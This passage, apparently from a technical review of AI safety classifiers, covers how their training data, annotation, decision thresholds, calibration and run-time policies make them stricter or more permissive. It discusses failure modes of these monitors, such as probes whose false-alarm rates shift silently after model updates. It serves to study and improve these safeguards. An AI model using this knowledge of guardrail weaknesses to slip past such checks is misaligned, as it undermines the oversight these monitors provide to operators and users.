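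*SafetyPairs* (2025) found that adding matched safe versions of unsafe images helped small classifiers generalise when they had 2 to 32 training examples per class.

Near-boundary examples are a small part of typical training data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) ran a trained classifier four times on each prompt in WildGuard's training data, and the classifier labeled 85% of them correctly all four times. The study treats prompts that were labeled correctly two or three times as close to the boundary and repeats them in a second round of training.

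How developers label long conversations also affects how permissive a classifier is. *CompanionSafe* (2026) trained two versions of a classifier for AI companions, each on 6,813 safe and 10,033 unsafe examples. One learned from full conversations, and the other from examples that tie the unsafe label to the first offending turn. The false-alarm rate was 45.9% for the first version and 27.1% for the second. The ratio of safe to unsafe examples cannot explain the drop, because it was the same in both versions. Presumably the second version no longer learned to treat the harmless turns before an offence as signs of harm.

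However, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. If recall had not changed, a 19-point drop in the false-alarm rate would have raised accuracy by more than that on any test where over 17% of the items were safe. So recall probably fell too, and part of the change was a move towards permissiveness.

### Boundary and baseline false alarms

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. In a boundary false alarm, the classifier flags a safe prompt that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about detecting malware. In a baseline false alarm, it flags ordinary traffic with no such resemblance, perhaps because of odd formatting or an aggressive tone. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that each kind needs its own training data. Thousands of recipes and homework questions teach a classifier little about malware analysis, and a training set full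 of malware questions may leave it prone to flagging anything unfamiliar.

HaloGuard's training data has about 1.26 million examples. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts. The developers divided their policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories and wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful one. The counterpart keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as history, journalism or law enforcement. Disguises such as role-play appear in both harmful and harmless examples, so they don't indicate the label.

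On seven English test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model (0.8 billion parameters) has a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and reaches an average F1 of 90.9. The report's comparison with Qwen3Guard covers only that model's strict mode. On ToxicChat, HaloGuard scores 83.5, far above the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode but barely above the 82.8 that Qwen3Guard scores in loose mode. HaloGuard's developers also used the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard's data and Aegis as style examples, which may have improved its results on the tests from those datasets.

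*HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for its 4-billion-parameter model. One table lists 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses, which would make the model slightly stricter than the smaller one. Another lists 3.5% and 9.6%, which would make it slightly more permissive. The paper also includes no version trained without the boundary examples or without the ordinary ones, so its results cannot show how much either kind contributes.

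HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that the test set was wrong in 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. One supposed miss was a request for a joke about men. The developers applied HaloGuard's own policy and reviewed only cases where the model disagreed with the test labels, so the 77% partly reflects a policy that permits more than the test sets do. The false-alarm result is more convincing because it goes against the developers' interest.

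The ratio does not fully explain the results in other languages. The table gives the smaller model's error rates and the harmful share of its training data for each language group.

| Language group | Harmful share in training | False-alarm rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
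| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The averages published with these rates match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts. That test's only Indic language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai, so the last two rows are probably results for Hindi and Thai alone.

The Indic languages have three times as many false alarms as English and four times as many as the European group. The ratio of harmful to safe training examples doesn't explain this. It is lower for the Indic languages than for English, which should give them fewer false alarms, and it is nearly the same for the European group. The Indic languages also have more misses than either, so the model is worse at recognising harm in them. The report attributes this to thin coverage of these languages and recommends adding more and cleaner Indic examples near the boundary between safe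 and harmful.

The false-alarm rate on the English prompts in PolyGuardPrompts is 22.1%, about five times the 4.3% on the seven English test sets, while the miss rate is 0.3% instead of 9.5%. The classifier therefore appears to have been stricter on PolyGuardPrompts. A different threshold or model version may explain this better than different labels, because much of PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same corpus as WildGuardTest, one of the seven English sets.

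### What annotators bring to the labels

The formula takes the labels as given, but annotators apply the same instructions differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied the rules annotators follow in practice by fitting a simple model to each annotator's labels. The model's inputs were things present in the text, such as a mention of a weapon. In a check with two simulated annotators, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe, the fitted models recovered the difference.

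They then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations and experts supplied reference labels. Annotators were asked to judge the chatbot's answer, but some called it unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts counted such answers as safe.

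Oesterling and colleagues treat the first habit as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as signs of an unclear policy. Better instructions would correct the misunderstanding, but someone has to decide where the line should be before the policy can be made clear. A classifier trained on the uncorrected labels would learn all three habits and become stricter on answers to harmful prompts.

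The method is better at finding extra strictness than extra permissiveness, because the fitted models contain only reasons to call a text unsafe, and the researchers looked for reasons that individual annotators had and the experts lacked. The study therefore does not show that annotators are generally stricter than experts.

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels by majority vote, which also affects strictness. If two of five annotators call a text unsafe, it is labeled "safe" under majority vote but would be labeled "unsafe" if one objection were enough. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had reasons for objecting that the majority vote removed. For example, millennial annotators were more likely than older ones to object when a chatbot responded to a claim that the Earth is flat by kindly changing the subject to Mount Everest. The researchers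 suggest adding such groups' rules to the majority's, which would represent more views but could only make the labels stricter.

### When language models write the labels

Large training sets need more labels than people can provide. Several versions of Qwen voted on the labels missing from Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million examples, and their labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against a set of human labels. An F1 of 0.9 means that one label in ten is wrong, if half the items are unsafe and misses and false alarms are equally common. Voting removes errors that the models make independently, but not those they share, and models from one family probably share many.

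When Oesterling and colleagues had five models from OpenAI and Alibaba label answers about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items, including pairs from the same family. A developer who replaces one labelling model with another could therefore unknowingly change a large share of the training labels near the boundary between safe and unsafe, even if the written policy stays the same.

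Qwen3Guard may have picked up its caution about political topics from the Qwen models that labelled its training data. In strict mode, it raised 21 false alarms on the 532 safe prompts in Chu and colleagues' Taiwan test, and 18 of these were on political topics. One flagged prompt was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. It contains none of the false political claims that Qwen3Guard's policy prohibits, although a strict reader might object to the impersonation. The caution could also come from the language model underneath the classifier, or from the human examples that guided the vote.

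Model refusals can also distort the training data. HaloGuard's developers used language models to translate their examples, and the models refused some of the harmful ones, typically 5% to 20% per language. Losing 20% of the unsafe examples lowers the log-odds by 0.22, about a third of the effect of doubling the safe ones. A second model checked whether the translations had kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30, although a manual review found them accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic and some other African languages because it would have removed nearly all the harmful examples.

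An earlier version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm. Its developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so almost every non-English example in the training data was unsafe. The classifier flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

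## How the decision threshold sets the position

A classifier gives each text a score, based on its training, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. An operator can make the classifier stricter or more permissive by changing the threshold, without retraining, but this often has little effect because many classifiers give scores so close to 0 or 1 that a wide range of thresholds produces almost the same labels. Changing the threshold also can't correct cases where a classifier scores mild content above serious content.

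### From two words to a score

A classifier built on a language model writes its label as text. Before it writes each word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. An operator can take the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the label appears and normalise them so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

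Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without a key, and the classifier's logits are 2.0 for "safe" and 1.5 for "unsafe". Their exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48, so the score is 4.48 / (7.39 + 4.48), or 0.38. The classifier flags this prompt if the threshold is 0.3 but passes it if the threshold is 0.5.

Most users of a classifier never calculate this score and simply let the model write the likelier of the two labels, which here is "safe". With two labels, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Chu and colleagues, who recovered scores for Llama Guard from its first output word, describe such classifiers as having a fixed decision threshold. This threshold is a side effect of how language models produce text, and nobody chose it for a particular product.

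A threshold of 0.5 suits only some conditions, such as when safe and unsafe texts are equally common. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes this, and its classifier flags a text when the label "unsafe" explains it better than the label "safe". Suppose an ideal classifier was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts and now receives traffic in which 5% of prompts are unsafe. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a prompt is unsafe by 5/95, so a prompt with a score of 0.5 has only a 5% chance of being unsafe. A prompt needs a score of 0.95 before it is as likely to be unsafe as safe. An operator may still want to flag at 0.5, because missing an unsafe prompt can be worse than flagging a safe one, but that requires deciding how to weigh the two errors.

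Some products do offer the threshold as a setting. Wang and Li's platform, described in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), has presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and accepts a different threshold with each request. They argue that Qwen3Guard can't work this way because it writes its label inside a line of text and not as the first word. But the label still has a probability at the point where it appears, and Ding, Li and colleagues calculated scores for Qwen3Guard in *FlexGuard* (2026). Their formula includes the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial".

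### Scores close to 0 and 1

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) examined the scores of nine classifiers on 12 test sets. On the prompts of WildGuardTest, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence (the probability of the chosen label) between 90% and 100%. Those prompts therefore scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 would not change their labels.

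A threshold can still be useful when a classifier's scores are extreme. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 look alike, but the underlying differences between the logits are 6.9 and 11.5, and a threshold between them separates the two texts. Karne and Balaji improved results on robot instructions by resetting thresholds, which shows that such scores can still rank texts usefully. An operator has to find the threshold by measuring scores on real traffic, because round numbers such as 0.3 and 0.7 may all fall in a part of the range that contains no scores.

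The problem is worse for classifiers that write out their reasoning before the label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a reasoning classifier with one that gives only a label. It found that 99.8% of the reasoning classifier's scores were at 0 or 1, presumably because the written reasoning had settled the answer before the model reached the label. When false alarms were limited to 1% of safe items, the reasoning classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. If more than 1% of the safe items score exactly 1, no threshold can separate them from the unsafe items that also score 1.

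Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for using the probability it assigns to the label. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the two on safety and on detecting false statements by chatbots. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, stated confidence gave an average recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10% without it, and recall fell to zero on several datasets. Label probabilities did better at such low false-alarm rates.

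### How far the scores are from true probabilities

Expected calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct labels, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 800 texts with an average confidence of 98% and gets 85% of them right, then labels another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5, or 11.4 percentage points.

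By coincidence, that is also MD-Judge's average error on chatbots' answers, the lowest Liu and colleagues found. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average error, 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, 28.5%. Each classifier's error varied widely between test sets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set.

A high calibration error can also come from a disagreement about policy. A strict classifier that confidently flags the borderline prompts in OpenAI's set counts as overconfident there, even if it applies its own policy correctly. NVIDIA's Defensive and Permissive classifiers differ only in how training treated ambiguous examples, so comparing them tests this explanation. On OpenAI's set, Liu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 30.2% for Defensive and 15.7% for Permissive. On Aegis, the order reverses, as it did for F1, with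 16.4% for Defensive and 22.6% for Permissive.

Newer classifiers still have this problem. Lek and colleagues report an average error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard on seven test sets, close to WildGuard's figure in 2024, although the test sets differ. They report an error of 8.8% for their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. LLaDA-Guard hides words in the text and estimates how well each label predicts them, so its score depends on the whole text rather than a single output word.

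In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated classifiers as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven test sets. Calibration error ranged from 13% to 37% for the general-purpose models, and the dedicated classifiers did better. Of the five models Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest error and flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

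Temperature scaling, the standard fix for miscalibration, divides the difference between the two logits by a constant T before calculating the score. With T = 3, a difference of 4 shrinks to 1.33, and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.79. Hu fitted one constant per model and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the same method cut the label-only classifier's error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

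Temperature scaling leaves the strictness of the default labels unchanged. It divides the difference between the two logits by a positive number, which can't change the sign, so every text stays on the same side of 0.5. The order of the texts stays the same too. Scaling makes thresholds easier to interpret but adds no new operating points, because every threshold on the new scores corresponds to one on the old scores. With T = 3, for example, flagging at 0.7 after scaling is the same as flagging at 0.93 before it.

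Contextual calibration does change labels. It estimates the model's bias toward a label regardless of the text and corrects for it, which shifts the difference between the logits instead of shrinking it. An operator who applies it only to get more accurate probabilities may therefore also make the classifier stricter or more permissive. In tests by Liu and colleagues, contextual calibration worked well on prompts, while temperature scaling worked better on answers.

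### Tuning the threshold for three levels of strictness

Ding and colleagues at ByteDance and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University built FlexBench to test whether tuning a classifier's threshold can adapt it to different policies. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot answers in English, drawn from existing test sets. Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Among prompts involving personal data, for example, one that mentions only a surname is low, one that asks for someone's name and address is high, and one that asks for a full identity number is extreme.

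The tiers define three regimes. The strict regime treats only benign items as safe, the moderate regime adds the low tier, and the loose regime adds the moderate tier as well. A language model proposed a tier for each item, and human annotators corrected it. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the answers, so the boundaries between tiers are often debatable.

Ding and colleagues chose a threshold for each open classifier and regime on a separate validation set. They did not use GPT-5's scores, and instead gave it written rubrics for each regime. The table shows F1 on prompts and includes a calculated row for a program that flags everything.

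| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned threshold | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard 7B, tuned threshold | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned threshold | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5, rubrics | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard 8B, tuned threshold | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard scores 16 points lower in its worst regime than in its best, a 19.2% drop. GPT-5 scores 6.6 points lower, an 8.5% drop. Ding and colleagues conclude that neither tuning the threshold nor rewriting the instructions gives stable results when the required strictness changes.

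Part of Qwen3Guard's drop in F1 comes from the changing share of unsafe prompts in the test. They make up 50% of prompts in the strict regime, 37.5% in the moderate regime and 25% in the loose regime, and F1 falls as that share falls. A classifier that missed 17% of unsafe prompts and flagged 17% of safe ones in every regime would have F1 scores of 83, 79 and 71. By that estimate, about 12 points of Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop could come from the changing mix, and only about 4 from less accurate classification.

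The results on answers are better evidence of a real problem. Qwen3Guard's tuned F1 on answers is 69.2 in the strict regime, 81.2 in the moderate regime and 79.5 in the loose regime. The score is lowest in the strict regime, even though the higher base rate of harmful answers there should raise it, so Qwen3Guard must be much worse at telling slightly harmful answers from benign ones than at telling serious harm from everything else.

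Tuning also changed little. On prompts, WildGuard scored slightly lower with tuned thresholds than with its default labels in all three regimes. Llama Guard 3's scores in the moderate and loose regimes were identical to two decimals with and without tuning, for both prompts and answers. But in the strict regime, tuning raised its F1 on prompts from 48.3 to 66.7, the same score a program would get by flagging everything. Tuning also lowered WildGuard's F1 on answers in the moderate regime from 77.5 to 54.5, which is again the score for flagging everything.

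These figures suggest that the tuning often had only two useful options, keeping the default labels or flagging everything. This would happen if the scores were crowded near 0 and 1 and the candidate thresholds were too widely spaced to separate them. A finer search might have found better settings, so the results for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard probably understate how much adjusting the threshold can help.

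Qwen3Guard gained more from tuning, but an operator could get most of that gain by switching modes instead. On prompts, its strict mode scores 82.6 in the strict regime and its loose mode scores 66.7 in the loose regime, both within half a point of the tuned threshold. In the moderate regime, the tuned threshold scores about 4 points higher than the better mode. On answers, the untuned loose mode beats the tuned threshold in all three regimes.

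### Why a threshold can't sort by severity

A threshold splits a classifier's ranked list of texts in two, and moving it doesn't change their order. Moving the threshold is therefore enough to apply a more permissive policy only if the classifier scores every text the policy permits below every text it prohibits.

Training on two labels does little to teach a classifier to rank content by severity. A crude insult and a request for a bomb recipe are both labelled "unsafe", so the classifier learns to push both scores towards 1. The remaining differences in score mostly reflect how confident the classifier is that the content is unsafe. An obvious insult might score 0.99 and a carefully disguised request for a poison 0.70. An operator who wants to allow such insults has to set the threshold above 0.99, which also lets the request for poison through.

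A classifier's certainty also depends on features unrelated to severity. Lek and colleagues give an example in which moving the words "credit card details" within a request can reverse the classifier's label.

A classifier's certainty and a request's severity often go together, because blatant requests tend to be both serious and easy to recognise. But a threshold is least reliable where a policy permits something easy to spot, such as profanity, and prohibits something people tend to disguise.

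### Training a classifier to score severity

FlexGuard, the classifier that Ding and colleagues built alongside the test, gives each text a category and a severity score from 0 to 100. Its base model is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The training texts come from WildGuard's data and *AEGIS2.0*, which have only safe and unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues produced the severity scores in two steps.

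First, a language model scored each text according to a written rubric and explained its reasons. On a sample of 1,000 texts, its scores agreed fairly well with the tiers that people assigned, with rank correlations of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for answers. Ding and colleagues then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 40 for texts originally labelled safe, and between 40 and 100 for texts originally labelled unsafe. A score of 50, for example, became 20 if the original label was safe and 70 if it was unsafe. FlexGuard's default threshold is also 40, so an operator who keeps it uses the original annotators' division between safe and unsafe.

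The base model first learned to imitate the explanations and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the right category and for giving scores close to the target. An operator can use thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three regimes or tune the thresholds on a small labelled set.

With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard averages 81.8 on prompts and 80.3 on answers across the three regimes. The best competitor on prompts, ByteDance's general-purpose model Doubao-1.8 with rubrics, averages 77.3. On answers, Qwen3Guard's loose mode averages 77.8 without tuning. FlexGuard's score on prompts falls by about 6 points between the strict and loose regimes, while the change in base rate would lower the score of a classifier with fixed error rates by about 12.

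Ding and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the same base model, which help explain the improvement. A version trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on prompts, even with tuned thresholds. Another version, trained on continuous scores drawn at random from a low range for safe texts and a high range for unsafe ones, averaged 64.6. The version trained on the rescaled rubric scores averaged 77.9, before any reinforcement learning. A continuous scale therefore helps little unless the training scores reflect severity.

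However, the comparison favours FlexGuard, because Ding and colleagues built the test and the same rubrics define both its tiers and FlexGuard's training scores. Part of FlexGuard's lead may therefore come from training on this definition of severity, which the other classifiers were not trained on. On public test sets with their original labels, FlexGuard averages 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode and slightly below the 84.4 of BingoGuard, a classifier that predicts severity levels. On answers, it leads Qwen3Guard's loose mode by less than a point. A test with severity labels from other annotators would show whether the advantage holds for an operator with a different view of what is serious.

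### When a model update moves the scores

A well-chosen threshold can stop working when an operator updates the model that produces the scores. This risk is particularly high for probes, small classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations instead of its text. A probe takes little extra compute because the chatbot already computes the activations, but the probe's scores depend on the chatbot's weights.

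In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim trained probes on the activations of open models and set each threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts. They then replaced each model with a newer version but kept the same probe and threshold. They compared 18 combinations of update and dataset in two groups, and counted a guardrail as failing if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

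In the first group, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. Most of these updates replaced a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. In the second group, the rate doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. These were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a chatbot operator would normally do. But the groups also differ in how the probe read the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the gap.

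The largest increases and decreases both came from updates to Mistral-7B:

| Update | False-alarm rate | Recall | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model v0.1 to instruction-following version | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Instruction-following version v0.1 to v0.2 | fell to about a twentieth | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first update made the guardrail far stricter. It lowered the criterion c from 1.29 to 0.11, nearly as large a change as switching Qwen3Guard between its loose and strict modes. The second update made the guardrail far more permissive. After each update, the probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones almost as well as before, so recognition barely changed.

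A uniform shift in the scores alone can produce such a change. If the scores of safe prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of them. If an update raises all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%, even though the prompts stay in the same order. Real updates also alter the spread of the scores. In the second group, the change calculated from only the average and spread of the new scores for safe prompts was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cases. These cases included other layers of the models.

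An operator who monitors only how well the probe ranks prompts would miss the problem. Shire and Kim applied published criteria that use the area under the ROC curve to detect outdated probes, and these criteria identified none of the 18 cases. Measuring the false-alarm rate directly works much better and requires only a stored set of safe prompts. In the first group, choosing a new threshold on 1,000 such prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in every case, so a 1% target gave a rate between 0.98% and 1.02%. Recall then depends on the updated model. In the case with the largest increase, recall was 35%, compared with 40% originally.

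A little extra training can have the same effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. After the same number of steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards what the probe recognises as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run on one model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

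Classifiers that read text, such as Llama Guard, are less affected when the operator replaces only the chatbot, because they still give the same prompt the same score. Their performance on answers can still change, because the new chatbot writes differently. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's calibration error on answers to adversarial prompts ranged across ten chatbots from 17% for Qwen to 37% for Koala. A new version of the classifier itself can shift every score, so a threshold tuned on one version has to be checked again on the next.

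## Classifiers that read their policy at run time

Where a threshold can't separate permitted from prohibited content, an operator can use a classifier that takes a written policy with every request, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma or DynaGuard. In principle, the policy alone determines how strict these classifiers are. Changing the guidance in the prompt can raise one model's false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 50%. But two models with the same policy still differ in what they prohibit, and some classifiers barely respond to a new policy because of how their developers trained them.

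### How the policy reaches the classifier

Most classifiers infer their policy from thousands of examples that developers have labeled under it, so changing the policy requires retraining, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as an input, along with the content to classify, and writes out its reasoning before its conclusion. The policy need not concern safety. A gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating.

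Granite Guardian takes a criterion in a block of text placed after the content to be judged. It answers "yes" if the content meets the criterion and "no" if it doesn't, with or without written reasoning. According to Ollama, which distributes software for running models locally, the criterion can be a rule about format or length. IBM also supplies ready-made criteria, such as profanity and jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules). In sample code for an earlier version, IBM notes that the model applies a default definition of "harm" if the developer specifies nothing.

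ShieldGemma takes a safety guideline as part of its input. DynaGuard takes a list of rules and a conversation, and judges whether the chatbot broke any of the rules. Examples in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) include "Do not give discounts" and a rule that limits returns to recent orders.

### Training a model to follow unfamiliar rules

Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Language models wrote a conversation for each policy, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, checked it against one rule at a time. A conversation that broke any rule counted as a violation. Because the rules change from one example to the next, a classifier can't learn the right labels just by memorising which subjects are harmful.

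They trained DynaGuard on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. To test what each kind of data contributes, they also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different mixes. The table shows F1 on WildGuard's test set and on 543 conversations whose rules did not appear in training.

| Training examples | WildGuard's test set | New rules |
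|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 safety | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 policy | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on safety examples alone greatly improved detection of ordinary harm but raised the score on new rules by less than 7 points. Following a policy is evidently a separate skill that needs its own training. The model in the last row was trained on as many policy examples as the one in the third row but scored 3.6 points lower on new rules. The additional safety examples may have interfered slightly with following the rules, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

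OpenAI gives more detail about Safety Reasoner, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, than about gpt-oss-safeguard itself. It trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under a policy. If the experts usually resolved unclear passages in favour of "safe", the model could learn to do the same under other policies.

IBM trained Granite Guardian 4.1 on human annotations and on synthetic data from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the company's own list of risks guided the training of Granite Guardian models. When an operator writes a custom criterion, the model therefore probably has to generalise from IBM's definitions. ShieldGemma probably has to generalise in the same way when a guideline goes beyond the four policies that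 Google advertises for it.

### The clauses that push towards "safe"

Artificial Analysis had to write a policy for each of the run-time classifiers in its comparison. Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard prohibits both requests for harmful content and "harmful" depictions of it in nine areas. It exempts any "benign mention" in education, news, fiction and similar uses, meaning one made "without seeking to enable harm".

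The exemption is the most obvious part of the policy that makes a "safe" verdict more likely, but other parts do too. Any subject outside the nine areas passes by default. The word "harmful" before "depiction" lets a classifier pass a description it considers harmless. Each of the policy's three safe examples, such as a question about how to protect children from online predators, resembles something prohibited. The three unsafe examples are blatant, and none uses fiction or education as a pretext, so the examples show when to pass a doubtful prompt but never when to flag one.

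The policy texts for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma have similar exemptions but different prohibitions. Granite Guardian's prohibits jailbreak attempts, which the other two texts leave out. ShieldGemma's prohibits content that "helps someone harm themselves or others", while Granite Guardian's more broadly prohibits any message that contains or requests the listed content. Artificial Analysis describes ShieldGemma's guideline as broader than Google's four policies, but the guideline omits sexually explicit material, which is one of the four. The three models' scores therefore partly reflect differences in their policies.

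Granite Guardian's template ends with a question about whether the assistant's text meets the criterion, but Artificial Analysis tested only user prompts, with no assistant text. A model that took the question literally would answer "no" every time.

### One prompt with and without the exemptions

Suppose a user writes, "Write a scene for my novel in which a con man talks a widow out of her savings." The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard prohibits fraud. But the scene is fiction, and nothing suggests that the user wants to defraud anyone, so the prompt is a benign mention and the correct label is "safe".

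If the operator deletes the definition of a benign mention and the references to fiction and other exempt uses, the remaining text prohibits harmful depictions of fraud. The prompt is a request for a depiction of fraud. A strict reader would flag it because the policy no longer has an exception for stories, while a permissive reader would pass it because a scene in a novel harms nobody. The label then depends on how the classifier tends to interpret the word "harmful". If the operator deletes that word too, the policy clearly requires a flag.

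The exemptions don't settle every case either. If the user asks for the con man's full telephone script, the scene is still fiction, but a real fraudster could use the script. The classifier then has to decide, without guidance from the policy, whether the user is "seeking to enable harm".

Artificial Analysis tested only the version with exemptions, so its results can't show how many misses the exemptions add or how many false alarms they prevent.

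### Llama Guard and Llama 4 under Bluesky's policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested whether models can apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social media platform. They collected 4,000 posts with text and images, in four sets of 1,000:

- random posts
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
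- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, which should be safe

Two of the researchers judged each post independently, and a third settled most of the disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. They considered 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the labelled posts, 34.6% of the lookalikes and none of the posts from organisations. "Unsafe" means a post needs a label, so it includes nudity that Bluesky permits behind a warning.

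Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 once with its own policy and once with Bluesky's. They compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model Meta based it on. They also tested Shieldstral, a Mistral classifier that accepts policies at run time, and a general-purpose Mistral model. The table gives recall and the false-alarm rate, which is calculated from the published precision and flagging rates. The last two columns cover the lookalikes, which include about 340 unsafe posts. The published rates imply that the random posts include only 24 unsafe ones, so recall there is uncertain.

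| Model and policy | Random: recall | Random: false alarms | Lookalikes: recall | Lookalikes: false alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 42% | 11% | 47% | 16% | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's | 50% | 6% | 52% | 14% | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's | 83% | 5% | 93% | 26% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's | 96% | 33% | 96% | 49% | 1.8 | −0.9 |
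| Mistral, Bluesky's | 88% | 8% | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | −0.6 |

Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy made it slightly more accurate but barely changed its criterion for flagging posts. The clearest benefit was on posts from organisations, where its false-alarm rate fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. Llama 4 flagged 2.0% of these posts.

Llama Guard often passed rude posts and graphic images, even though Bluesky's policy explicitly covers both. It missed targeted insults and profanity that Llama 4 labelled as rude, and it judged some nudity to be not explicit and therefore safe. Missing categories may therefore not fully explain its low recall for harassment and profanity in the test by Harsh and colleagues. Its training seems to matter more than the list of categories in its prompt.

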